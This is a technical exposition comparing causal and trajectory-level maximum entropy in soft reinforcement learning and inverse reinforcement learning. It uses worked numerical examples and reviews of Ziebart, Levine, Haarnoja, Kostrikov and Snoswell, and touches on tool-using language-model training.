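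By the luck formula, a trajectory's total reward plus the surprise of its actions under the causal policy equals V(s₁) + L(τ), where V(s₁) is the soft value of the starting state and L(τ) is the luck along the way. Without random outcomes, L(τ) is zero, so the sum is the same on every trajectory and there is no risk to seek or avoid. For example, with two actions worth 1 and 0 at temperature 1, the better action yields 1 + 0.313 and the worse one yields 0 + 1.313, both equal to 1.313.

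The gap is also zero when all the states that may follow an action have the same value, as with the ten equally good states or the song on the radio. A positive gap does not change the policy in a state if it is the same for every action. If both of a driver's roads end at the same lottery, optimism about the lottery raises the value of each road equally, so it does not affect the choice between them. It can still affect an earlier decision about whether to drive at all.

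Low randomness doesn't guarantee a small gap. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues measure randomness by the entropy of the transitions, but the gap depends on how much the outcomes' values vary relative to the temperature. The action that yields 2 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 otherwise would score only 0.08 on a scale like theirs, yet at temperature 1 its gap is 10. An action that leads to any of a thousand equally good states with equal probability would score 1, the maximum, but its gap would be zero.

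## Soft reinforcement learning

Soft reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy to the reward it maximises. Its best-known algorithms, soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, use the causal backup, so they don't share the optimism of the dynamics-weighted rule. We derived that backup by maximising causal entropy, but Levine and Fu et al. both derive it from control as inference. They approximate the dynamics-weighted distribution with a distribution that has the true dynamics.

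### Approximating the target with the true dynamics

Variational inference replaces a distribution that is hard to work with by the closest member q of a simpler family, where "closest" means having the smallest KL divergence. Here the target is the distribution of trajectories given the event O that every step was optimal. For any q, Jensen's inequality gives

log P(O) ≥ E_q[log P(τ,O) − log q(τ)]

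The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. It equals log P(O) minus D(q‖P(τ|O)), so raising the bound brings q closer to the target.

Both logarithms inside the bound are sums with one term per factor. Leaving out a constant from the uniform action probabilities, they are

log P(τ,O) = log P(s₁) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) + Σ r(sₜ,aₜ)

log q(τ) = log q(s₁) + Σ log q(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

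If q could be any distribution, the best choice would be the target itself, altered dynamics included. Levine and Fu and colleagues instead require q to have the true starting distribution and the true transition probabilities. The first two terms are then the same in both lines and cancel when we subtract. What remains is

E_q[Σ (r(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

This objective is expected reward plus causal entropy, and we know that the backup E[V(s')] maximises it. Levine therefore describes Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method as equivalent to this method.

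The cancellation also helps in practice because it removes from the objective the term log P(s'|s,a), which an agent can't evaluate unless it knows the dynamics. The agent then only has to observe what happens and know the probabilities of its own actions.

### Why the restriction removes the optimism

Restricting q is normally a cost of variational inference. If q treats two correlated variables as independent, for example, it misses their correlation, and a richer family would do better. There is a shortfall in the gamble as well. The logarithm of the total weight of all trajectories is 2.866, and no q with the true dynamics gets closer than 1.007:

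| Approximation q | Lower bound | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Altered dynamics, dynamics-weighted policy | 2.866 | 0 |
| True dynamics, causal policy | 1.007 | 1.859 |
| True dynamics, always safe | 1.000 | 1.866 |
| True dynamics, dynamics-weighted policy | −2.795 | 5.661 |

Only the altered dynamics would close the gap. The exact answer is the optimistic one, so here we want the approximation to fall short.

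The last row may be surprising, because its policy has exactly the same action probabilities as the target. To see why it fits so badly, we can split the divergence into a part for choices and a part for outcomes:

D(q‖target) = D(π‖π*) + π(risky) × D(P‖q*)

Here π* is the dynamics-weighted policy, P the true odds of the gamble and q* the altered odds. The last divergence is 6.698, which equals the optimism we measured earlier for the risky action. The approximation is therefore penalised for gambling by the same amount that the target overvalues it. Minimising the total subtracts this penalty from the value of gambling, which falls from 2.698 to −4, and the probability of gambling falls from 0.845 to 0.0067. In longer problems, the same subtraction happens at every step, with a penalty that also includes the optimism of later steps.

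### When the reward really is a log-probability

The repair assumes that rewards are amounts to be averaged, such as money or minutes. In the earlier lamp example, the lamp lights with probability 0.100 if the agent gambles and 0.018 if it plays safe, so an agent whose only goal is to light the lamp should always gamble. The causal rule ranks the two actions the wrong way round for this goal because it uses the average of the log-probability, which is −9 for gambling and −4 for playing safe. The logarithm of the average probability ranks them correctly, at −2.3 for gambling and −4 for playing safe.

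This is a problem for Fu and colleagues, because they describe tasks by events and ask the agent to make those events likely. For random dynamics they recommend the variational version, which maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the event, plus a constant. The policy that maximises this bound may make the event less likely than another policy would. In the gamble, the causal policy lights the lamp in 1.9 per cent of episodes, while always gambling lights it in 10 per cent. So exponentiating outcomes is a mistake if the numbers are rewards, but not if they are log-probabilities of success and success is all that matters.

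The two backups also handle discounting differently. Levine treats a discount factor γ as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the agent moves to a final state with no further reward. In the causal backup, this multiplies the average next value by γ. In the dynamics-weighted backup, it adds a random outcome even if the world is otherwise deterministic, and that outcome is a lucky one if rewards are negative. For example, if the next state is worth −10 and γ is 0.99, the causal backup uses −9.9, while the dynamics-weighted backup uses log(0.99 e⁻¹⁰ + 0.01 e⁰) = −4.60.

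### Learning soft values from samples

The backward recursion needs the transition probabilities and a list of all states. A robot usually has neither, so it has to learn action values from experience. In Q-learning, the agent stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then repeatedly moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards a target computed from one of these records. Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the target

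r + γ V(s')

where V(s') is the soft value of the next state, computed from the current estimates of Q. Ordinary Q-learning has the largest Q(s',a') in place of V(s').

The soft value V(s') contains exponentials, but only over the actions available in the one recorded next state s', and the agent controls which action it takes. The randomness of the dynamics enters afterwards, when the algorithm fits Q(s,a) by least squares to many targets of the form r + γV(s'). The least-squares fit to a set of targets is their average, so Q(s,a) approaches r + γ E[V(s')], the causal backup. The mistaken remark by Haarnoja and colleagues about the entropy of the whole trajectory therefore has no effect on the algorithm. For the proof of the backup equation, they refer to their appendix and to Ziebart's thesis.

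A programmer could start from the optimistic backup and arrive at the causal one by accident. With a single sampled next state, log E[exp V(s')] becomes log exp V(s') = V(s'), and least squares then takes the plain average of V(s'). If the program drew two next states for each update and took the log of the average of exp V(s'), the risky action would be worth −3.22 instead of −4, and its value would rise towards 2.70 with more draws per update.

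Soft actor-critic trains a separate network for the policy (the actor) alongside the action values (the critic). The original version, by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, has a third network for V. The follow-up, by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, drops the third network and uses the target

y = r + γ [Q(s',a') − α log π(a'|s')]

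where the algorithm draws a' from the current policy. Averaged over a', the bracket is the expected value of the next action plus α times the policy's entropy, which is the soft value of following the current policy from s'.

### One update, line by line

In the earlier driver example, the valley road floods one day in ten, and the driver can then turn back for a reward of −49 or wait for a reward of −50. Suppose α and γ are both 1 and the estimates have already reached their correct values, −4.869 for the valley road and −2 for the hill road. One update of soft actor-critic then goes as follows.

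1. Draw a record from memory. Here it reads: at home, took the valley road, reward 0, arrived at the flood.
2. Draw a next action from the current policy. At the flood, the policy turns back with probability 0.731, and we suppose that it does.
3. Estimate the soft value of the flooded state as −49 − log 0.731 = −48.687. Drawing "wait" would have given −50 − log 0.269, which is also −48.687.
4. Add the reward of 0, so the target is y = −48.687.
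5. Move the value of the valley road a small part of the way to the target. With a step of 1 per cent, it goes from −4.869 to −5.307.
6. Move the policy at home towards the exponential policy for the new values. If it gets all the way there, the probability of taking the valley road drops from 5.4 to 3.5 per cent.

On a dry day the target is 0, and step 5 raises the value of the valley road by 0.049. Nine such days raise it by 0.438, exactly as much as one flood lowers it, so the estimate fluctuates around the average.

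In practice, a neural network stores all the values. As precautions, the algorithm computes targets from a slowly changing copy of the network and trains two critics, using the lower of their estimates. Using two critics corrects a different kind of overestimation, which would occur even in a deterministic world. An agent that prefers actions with high estimated values tends to choose those whose estimates are too high.

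The follow-up paper also adjusts the temperature during training to keep the policy's average entropy near a chosen level. With the dynamics-weighted backup, lowering the temperature would also make the agent more optimistic.

Haarnoja and colleagues report that soft actor-critic did about as well as earlier algorithms on easy simulated robot tasks and much better on hard ones. But such simulators normally compute each next state deterministically, so these results are little evidence of how well the algorithm works under random dynamics. The argument for using its backup in that setting comes from the derivation.

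### Lucky transitions

Optimism can return whenever an algorithm applies an exponential or an upper quantile to a sampled target that depends on both the agent's choice and chance. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) encountered this problem in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* and found a way to avoid it.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. This makes ordinary Q-learning unreliable, because its target takes the maximum over all actions, including actions that never occur in the dataset and whose estimated values may be far too high. Kostrikov and colleagues use an upper expectile to approximate the best value among the actions that do occur, without evaluating the others. The κ-expectile of a set of numbers is the value m that minimizes the total squared error when errors for numbers above m have weight κ and errors for numbers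 below m have weight 1 − κ. It equals the mean at κ = 0.5 and approaches the largest number as κ approaches 1.

The direct way to use this is to fit Q(s,a) to an upper expectile of the targets r + γ Q(s',a'), taking s' and a' from the dataset. But these targets vary with both the choice of a' and the randomness of s', so, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out, a high target may come from a "lucky" transition rather than a good action.

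They solve this by fitting two functions. The state value V(s) is an upper expectile of Q(s,a) over the dataset's actions in s, so the expectile reflects only differences between actions. The action value Q(s,a) is a least-squares fit to r + γ V(s'), which averages over the random outcomes of each action. The table compares the two versions on the gamble, for a dataset in which half the episodes are safe and half are risky.

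| κ | Risky action, direct version | Risky action, two functions | Starting state, two functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.00 | −4 | −1.50 |
| 0.7 | −2.94 | −4 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | −4 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.17 | −4 | 0.95 |
| Limit of 1 | 5.00 | −4 | 1.00 |

When κ exceeds 0.93, the direct version ranks the gamble above the safe action. With two functions, raising κ only moves the value of the starting state towards 1, the true value of the best action.

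The final step of implicit Q-learning trains a policy to imitate the dataset's actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))), where β is an inverse temperature. This weight is also exponential, but it depends on Q, which already averages over outcomes, so a gamble that won gets the same weight as one that lost. With β = 1, the policy gambles with probability 0.0067, the same as the causal agent.

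Kostrikov and colleagues contrast their method with distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates how the return varies with chance outcomes. Estimating this distribution isn't optimistic in itself, but choosing actions by its upper end would be. For example, using the 95th percentile would give the gamble a value of +5.

This protection against luck depends on having enough data. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a least-squares fit recovers the average only if there is no sampling error. If the dataset contains a single gamble and that gamble won, Q for the risky action is 5, which reflects the lucky outcome rather than the average. When there are many possible states, most state-action pairs appear at most once in the dataset, so the averaging relies on the network giving similar values to similar pairs.

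The method is still in use, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches it in the same three steps. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as a typical κ and says that an upper expectile makes the value estimates more conservative than a simple average. This is backwards because an upper expectile is never below the mean. The estimates are conservative only compared with a maximum that includes actions outside the data.

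### Weighting whole trajectories

Another family of methods does not use value functions. The agent collects complete trajectories, gives each a weight that grows with its return, and trains the policy to imitate their actions according to those weights. Levine places reward-weighted regression and variational policy search in this family, and notes that some versions exponentiate the return to keep the weights positive. He warns that such methods do not handle risk properly when the dynamics are random.

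The gamble confirms this for exponentiated returns. In 1,000 episodes, the coin-tossing agent plays safe about 500 times, wins 50 times and loses 450 times. The safe episodes have a total weight of 500 × e = 1,359, the wins 50 × e⁵ = 7,421, and the losses 3. Imitating the weighted actions therefore gives the dynamics-weighted policy, which gambles 84.5 per cent of the time. If the agent collects new episodes with this policy and repeats the procedure, it gambles 96.8 per cent of the time after the second round and 99.4 per cent after the third.

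The exponential makes the agent favour the gamble, and weighting episodes by their plain returns doesn't have this effect. If we add 5 to every reward so that no weight is negative, the safe episodes have a total weight of 500 × 6 = 3,000 and the wins have 50 × 10 = 500. The new policy gambles 14 per cent of the time, and further rounds bring this down towards zero. Levine's warning covers the whole family, but his example is a different failure, which can occur without any randomness in the world. In his task, the actions −1 and +1 are good and 0 is bad, and a policy with a single peak settles on 0.

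These methods also show that using the true dynamics is not enough by itself. Imitating weighted trajectories minimises D(target‖q), in which the policy appears only in the average of −log π(a|s) under the target. The best policy therefore copies the target's action probabilities, and the agent gambles with probability 0.845 even though q has the correct odds. The variational repair minimises D(q‖target) instead. This divergence averages over trajectories generated by the policy and the true dynamics, so it penalises the policy for every outcome to which the target gives too little probability.

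### Language models

As we saw, the dynamics are deterministic when a language model writes a single reply, with each token as an action. Developers usually train such a model to earn a high reward r without moving far from an original model π₀, by subtracting α times the KL divergence between the two. Levine and Fu and colleagues both observe that a non-uniform starting policy can be absorbed into the reward. Here that means adding α log π₀ to the reward of each token and then maximising reward plus entropy as before. The best model gives a reply y to the prompt a probability proportional to

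π₀(y) exp(r(y)/α)

and the dynamics-weighted and causal rules agree on this.

Maximum causal entropy and trajectory-level maximum entropy stop agreeing once the model acts as an agent over several turns, because the result of a web search or the user's next message is random and outside the model's control. Levine and Fu and colleagues don't discuss this case, so what follows is an inference from their equations, not a measured result.

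Suppose a coding agent can either ask the user for help, for a reward of 0, or run a script. The script fixes the problem 30 per cent of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise breaks the program, for a reward of −1, so its expected reward is −0.4. Let α be 0.1, and let the original model choose each option half the time. Under the causal rule, the agent runs the script 1.8 per cent of the time. Under the dynamics-weighted rule, the script is worth 1 + 0.1 log 0.3 = 0.88, and the agent runs it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

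The training method determines which rule a developer gets. Policy-gradient methods increase the probability of actions in proportion to their sampled returns. If the KL penalty covers only the tokens that the agent wrote, the tool's probabilities cancel, as the dynamics did in the lower bound, and these methods follow the causal rule. Weighting whole transcripts by exp(r/α) and imitating them gives the dynamics-weighted policy. Keeping only the transcripts with the highest reward is a more extreme version of the same idea and would also give that policy. In the example, the agent ran the script in every transcript that earned 1.

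Developers often exclude the tool's output from the text that the model learns to imitate. This stops the model from learning to write lucky tool results, but the optimism remains because each transcript's weight still depends on how lucky the result was.

Methods that learn from comparisons between transcripts can have a similar problem. Direct preference optimisation, for example, has no separate reward model and uses α log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of a reply. For single replies, this is correct up to a constant for each prompt. When tool results are random, this quantity equals the reward minus the luck, by the luck formula, again up to a constant. If the agent runs the same script in two transcripts and only one succeeds, the two have the same log-ratio although their rewards differ by 2. If people compare transcripts by outcome, the method attributes the difference to the agent's words.

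The remedy from implicit Q-learning should also work here. A developer could train a value function that predicts the average final reward after each of the agent's messages, before the tool or the user responds, and weight the messages by this prediction. The developer could also estimate the average directly by running the same script several times from the same point, but this would take more computation.

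## Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes a rule that turns rewards into choices, then searches for rewards under which the rule reproduces a person's recorded behaviour. An error in the assumed rule therefore distorts the inferred rewards. For example, if the rule is optimistic and the person isn't, the fitted rewards have to compensate for the mismatch.

### Matching features

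In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looked for reward weights that make a person's observed behaviour optimal, but too many weights qualify, including all zeros. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng instead looked for policies whose average features match those of the recorded behaviour, because such policies earn the same reward as the person. They matched imperfect behaviour by mixing several deterministic policies, but many mixtures fit and they had no rule for choosing one. In maximum margin planning, from 2006, the weights must make the recorded behaviour score higher than every alternative by a margin. This gives a unique answer, but works badly if the person makes mistakes, because such weights may not exist.

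In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used entropy to choose among the matching distributions and tested the resulting model on the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. After discarding short, cyclic and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points.

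| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

In the action-based model, the driver takes each turn with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which is the value of the best route that begins with that turn. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn. Both first turns have the same value, so the route with its own first turn gets a probability of 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Under maximum entropy, the turn that leads to two routes has a soft value higher by log 2, so each route gets a probability of one third.

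Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that equal thirds are wrong if the two routes overlap almost completely, since a driver would hardly think of them as separate. They let the weight on entropy vary from state to state, in effect giving each state its own temperature. With a temperature near zero at the second fork, the extra route adds almost nothing to the value of the first turn, and the probabilities return to about 50, 25 and 25 percent.

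Because the road network was deterministic, the taxi study couldn't show any difference between trajectory-level and causal entropy.

### From the approximation to causal entropy

For random dynamics, the 2008 paper had only the dynamics-weighted approximation, which assumes that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, announced an exact approach. They defined an "uncontrolled" distribution that gives each trajectory the product of its transition probabilities, and maximised entropy relative to it. The recursion they printed is

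Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) Z(s'))

The Z inside the exponential is almost certainly a misprint for log Z. In a deterministic world, the formula should agree with the recursion for Z that the same paper gives for that case, in which each action contributes exp(r(s,a)) times the Z of the next state. It does so only if the exponent contains log Z. The gamble shows how much the missing logarithm matters. As printed, the exponents are 14.85 for the risky action and 2.72 for the safe one, so the agent would gamble 99.9995 per cent of the time. With log Z, writing V for log Z turns the formula into

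V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + E[V(s')])

which is the causal backup, and the agent gambles 0.67 per cent of the time.

The causal recursion was nearly in print before the term "maximum causal entropy", but it doesn't follow from the problem as the 2009 paper states it. If we allow any distribution over trajectories and maximise entropy relative to the uncontrolled distribution, we get the dynamics-weighted distribution, which changes the odds of the transitions. To get the causal recursion, we must also require that the transitions keep their true probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues included this requirement in 2010, when they posed the problem in terms of causally conditioned probabilities. They also rejected their 2008 approximation, now called the latent CRF, because it lacks the causal model's guarantee on prediction loss.

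### Fitting the weights

All these models have the same fitting procedure:

1. Start with a guess for the reward weights.
2. Work backwards from the last step to get the policy for those weights.
3. Work forwards from the first step to find how much of each feature the policy would produce on average.
4. Raise the weight of every feature that the record contains more of than the policy produces, and lower the others.
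5. Return to step 2 until the gaps close.

For the causal model, the gap in step 4 is exactly the gradient of the likelihood. The luck formula gives the log-probability of the recorded actions as R(τ) − V(s₁) − L(τ). If the record's transitions follow the true dynamics, the luck L(τ) averages to zero, which leaves the average reward in the record minus the soft value of the starting state. Slightly increasing the weight of one feature raises the average reward in proportion to the amount of that feature in the record, and raises V(s₁) in proportion to the amount expected under the model. The likelihood therefore stops rising when the two amounts are equal.

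Gleave and Toyer point out that the averaging step holds only approximately for a finite record. They also use the likelihood to learn rewards more general than weighted sums of features. If a neural network computes the reward, step 4 compares the reward's average gradient in the record with its average gradient under the policy. The maximum-entropy justification no longer applies, but they report that the method seems to work well in practice.

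### The inverse gamble

Suppose a person faces our gamble and takes the risk half the time. We know that the safe outcome is worth 1 and a loss is worth −5, but we don't know w, the value of winning. The temperature is 1.

A person who chooses each action half the time must value them equally. Under the causal rule, this means

0.1w + 0.9 × (−5) = 1, so w = 55

and under the dynamics-weighted rule,

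log(0.1e^w + 0.9e⁻⁵) = 1, so w = 3.30

Both models reproduce the person's choices exactly. Under the causal model, the prize must be large enough to justify a one-in-ten chance of winning it. Under the dynamics-weighted model, a modest prize is enough, because the model assumes that the person chooses as if they could secure a win for a small penalty in reward. An agent built to maximise expected reward with w = 3.30 would value the gamble at −4.17 and never take it.

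The causal answer is also the same at every temperature, since equal probabilities always mean equal values. The dynamics-weighted answer depends on how random we assume the person to be:

| Temperature α | w, causal | w, dynamics-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 55 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 55 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 55 | 43.1 |

We can find out which model is right about a person by changing the chance of winning. The causal model with w = 55 predicts that the person will gamble 99.8 per cent of the time when the chance is 20 per cent, and 4.7 per cent of the time when it is 5 per cent. The dynamics-weighted model with w = 3.30 predicts 67 and 33 per cent. Its predictions change less because the loss hardly affects them, so doubling the chance of winning only doubles the odds that the person gambles.

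The contrast between 55 and 3.30 arises only because we fixed the other two values. If all three are free, and we match how often each outcome occurs, both models can fit the record by making the three values equal. The dynamics then produce wins and losses in the right proportion, and the person chooses between the actions at random. Fitting that starts with all weights at zero would stop immediately, because the model's outcome frequencies would already match the record. We therefore can't infer from a single gamble how much someone likes winning, whichever entropy we use.

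With two gambles, the models can differ even if all the values are free to vary. A person who follows the causal rule with the original values of 1, 5 and −5 gambles 0.67 per cent of the time when the chance of winning is 10 per cent, and half the time when it is 60 per cent. From these two figures and the value of the safe outcome, the causal model recovers the other two values exactly. The dynamics-weighted model can't fit both figures, whatever the values. Its weight for gambling is an average of two positive numbers, weighted by the chances of winning and losing, so cutting the chance of winning to a sixth can't cut the weight to less than a sixth of what it was. If the model matches the person's behaviour when the chance of winning is 60 per cent, it must predict gambling at least 14 per cent of the time when the chance is 10 per cent.

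With a short record, matching the raw count of wins can also fail to give a finite w. Suppose the person from the first example gambles in five of ten plays and never wins. Five gambles have a 59 per cent chance of producing no wins. The model's expected number of wins is above zero at any finite w, so matching the count pushes w towards minus infinity. A single win in the five gambles would push w towards plus infinity, because even a person who always gambled would average only one win in ten plays.

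The remedy is again to compute the record's averages from the known odds. Five gambles should produce half a win, which makes w 55 again. Ziebart and colleagues had already mentioned a related remedy in a 2008 footnote: run the fitted policy in the known dynamics to improve the estimated averages, then fit again.

### The experiments of 2010

The 2010 paper compares causal entropy with the latent CRF in only one experiment, a pursuit-evasion game in which three agents take turns moving around a four-by-four grid. Each agent has a mobility between 0.2 and 1, which is the probability that an attempted move succeeds, and a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a cell with each of the others. Nobody is captured, so the game continues after two agents meet. Ziebart and colleagues report surprisingly rich behaviour, such as an evader that is spared because it helps its pursuer corner a more attractive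 victim.

The experiment used six randomly drawn sets of mobilities and utilities, with optimal policies computed for a range of time horizons in each set. The simulated agents picked a horizon at random and followed the optimal policy for it. The models received the mobilities and five trajectories of 40 steps, and had to predict the actions in a sixth. The score was perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actions the agents took. Assigning equal probability to four moves, for example, gives a perplexity of 4.

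The causal model consistently predicted better than the latent CRF. Ziebart and colleagues plot the two models' perplexities for three agents in six settings, but give no numbers in the text. They attribute the difference to the latent CRF's assumption that an agent can choose a lucky outcome by accepting a penalty. For example, an agent with a mobility of 0.2 fails in four moves out of five, but in the latent CRF it can make a move certain to succeed for a penalty of log 5, or about 1.6.

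The result is good evidence that the latent CRF misdescribes agents who plan with the true odds, because the simulated agents planned that way. It is weaker evidence about people, who may misjudge odds. Each setting also had only one test trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues had to fit the agents' policies in turn, because each policy forms part of the other agents' environment, and this procedure is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

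In a second experiment, Ziebart and colleagues simulated a helicopter hovering in place, with linear dynamics and random noise. They computed the optimal controller for a known quadratic cost and added noise to its actions to produce five flawed flights of 100 steps each. They learned one cost function from these flights with the causal model and another with maximum margin planning, then computed the optimal controller for each and measured its performance under the original cost. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function makes the flawed flights optimal. The causal model's controller did at least as well as the flights, and often better. With quadratic costs, it is guaranteed to do no worse, because a policy that matches the flights' average squares and products has the same expected cost as the flights, and the optimal controller for the learned cost can only improve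 on that policy.

This experiment compares maximum causal entropy with a margin method, so it doesn't test the two entropies against each other. A comparison with the latent CRF would have been informative, as the earlier example of pushing an object towards a target shows. Suppose the reward is −u²/2 − kx'²/2, where u is the push, x' is the final distance from the target and k is unknown, and the noise has variance 1. If a person pushes the object 40 per cent of the way on average, fitting the causal model gives k = 0.67. Fitting the dynamics-weighted model gives k = 2, because it treats the person as counting on the noise to help, so pushing this hard implies that they care a great deal about distance. If the person pushes the object halfway or further on average, no finite k makes the dynamics-weighted model fit.

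In a third experiment, the causal model predicted how a simulated mechanic tests and replaces parts in a car that won't start. Even with a tenth of the training data, it beat a model that counts how often each action has occurred before. This shows that the method can handle hidden states, but the experiment again didn't compare causal entropy with any other entropy.

### A defence of the original model

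Snoswell, Singh and Ye think in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that researchers abandoned the 2008 model too early. They object that its original presentation used a heuristic derivation for random dynamics and an algorithm that computes the feature averages only approximately. They say Ziebart confirmed the second point in correspondence.

Snoswell and colleagues' derivation needs no assumption about how much chance affects behaviour. Among all trajectory distributions p that match the recorded features, they choose the one with the smallest divergence from q, the uncontrolled distribution. The 2009 paper had stated the same problem, whose solution is exactly the dynamics-weighted distribution. They describe it as the model that agrees best with the dynamics, given the features.

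The solution can depart from the dynamics even when some policy could match the features without any departure. To see why, split the divergence:

D(p‖q) = −(entropy of the actions) + (divergence of p's transitions from the true ones)

Here each action's entropy depends only on what came before it. The minimum balances the two terms, so the model's transitions can differ from the true ones if this makes the actions more random. If we require the second term to be zero, we get maximum causal entropy. The derivation therefore rigorously explains where the dynamics-weighted distribution comes from, but it gives no reason to think that an agent who can't alter the dynamics would behave that way.

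The exact algorithm by Snoswell and colleagues is a similar case. The 2008 algorithm runs its optimistic policy under the true dynamics, whereas theirs computes how often each state occurs under the dynamics-weighted distribution itself, including the altered transitions. Their proof that the 2008 algorithm is wrong uses a world where every action leads to every state with equal probability. There, the 2008 algorithm gives equal visit frequencies for all states, whatever the rewards. The dynamics-weighted distribution makes rewarding states more frequent. With two states worth 1 and 0, the exact algorithm puts the agent in the better one 73 per cent of the time. The 2008 algorithm's averages are therefore wrong for the model, but they are right for the world, because an agent whose actions have no effect can't go where it prefers.

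In the inverse gamble, with the reward for playing safe fixed at 1 and the reward for losing at −5, the 2008 algorithm infers a reward for winning of w = 3.30, because its forward pass uses the true odds. The exact algorithm chooses w so that wins occur in 5 per cent of episodes under the model's own distribution, which gives w = 0.36. This makes winning worth less than playing safe, and the model predicts that the person gambles in 5 per cent of episodes and nearly always wins.

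If all three values are free, the exact algorithm treats luck as evidence of preference. It estimates different values for winning and losing only if the record's ratio of wins to losses differs from the true odds. If a person gambles 20 times and wins 4 times, when 2 wins were expected, the algorithm estimates that they value winning 0.81 more than losing. In longer problems, a person's other choices also provide evidence about these values, so the errors may be smaller.

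Despite this, the exact algorithm did well in Snoswell and colleagues' experiments. One task was FrozenLake, a 16-state game in which the player crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. They generated 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy, learned a reward function from them, and computed the optimal policy for that reward. They measured the error as the difference between this policy's value and the best possible value under the true reward, summed over all states.

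| Algorithm | Error | Log-likelihood of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 8 |
| 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31 |
| 2008, revised in 2010 | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33 |

The algorithm in the last row comes from an updated manuscript of the 2008 paper, which has the same optimistic model. Snoswell and colleagues never ran the causal model, so their results show that exact averages beat approximate ones within the dynamics-weighted model, but not how either would compare with causal entropy. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the treatment of chance, because the older algorithms require all demonstrations to have the same length, while games of FrozenLake end at different times.

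Even with many demonstrations, the exact algorithm's error on FrozenLake did not fall to zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to the game's randomness, which lets an optimal player reach the goal in only about 82 per cent of games. When they removed the failed games from the record, the error fell to 0.0. We would expect this from an optimistic model, because its altered dynamics make success much more likely than it really is. Failures then look intentional, and removing them makes the record fit those dynamics better. Under the true dynamics, an optimal player fails in about 18 per cent of games, so a model that uses them should not need the filter, though Snoswell and colleagues did not test this.

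Snoswell and colleagues also fitted 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of about 293,000 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest path, while the 2008 algorithm did much worse than both and no better than random weights. But the road network was again deterministic, so optimism can't explain the difference. The 2008 algorithm's poor result is also hard to reconcile with its success in Pittsburgh, although Ziebart and colleagues had considered only reasonably good routes there.

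### What later methods assume

Most later work on inverse reinforcement learning builds on one of the two models, but it isn't always obvious which. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids the backward recursion because a robot usually can't list all its states. It samples trajectories from a policy and estimates the feature averages by giving each trajectory the weight exp(R(τ))/q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability of sampling it. Gleave and Toyer classify the method as trajectory-level maximum entropy and consider it sound only if the dynamics are deterministic.

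A programmer who used the method in a random world anyway would know the policy's action probabilities but usually not the transition probabilities, and so would divide by the action probabilities alone. The sampled trajectories already reflect the transition probabilities, so the weighted trajectories would follow the dynamics-weighted distribution. Dividing by the transition probabilities too would give the unweighted rule, which is worse. Relative entropy IRL, a method from 2011, has the same difficulty. Snoswell and colleagues show that it minimises the same divergence as the 2008 model, with a baseline policy added to q, so it doesn't constrain transitions to their true probabilities either.

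Adversarial IRL, by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, trains a discriminator network to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from those of a policy network, and trains the policy to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Mai and colleagues say that the method relies on the causal framework, while Gleave and Toyer assume deterministic dynamics throughout their treatment. These descriptions are compatible because they concern different parts of the method.

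The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's reward f(s,a) minus log π(a|s) at each step. This maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, and averages over whatever outcomes occur. If training succeeds, f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, which under the causal rule is

r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s)

To recover the reward, we have to separate r from the two soft values. In a deterministic world, V(s') is the value of a single known state. With random outcomes, this term is an average that we can't compute without the dynamics, and many of the method's theoretical results no longer apply. So adversarial IRL can imitate somebody without optimism in a random world, but has weaker guarantees about the reward it recovers.

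Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, produces a policy without trying to recover a reward. Mai and colleagues also place it in the causal framework.

We can learn little about any of these rewards from success on standard benchmarks. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a constant positive reward for every step is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it meets a condition such as falling. An algorithm can therefore do well on Hopper while learning almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

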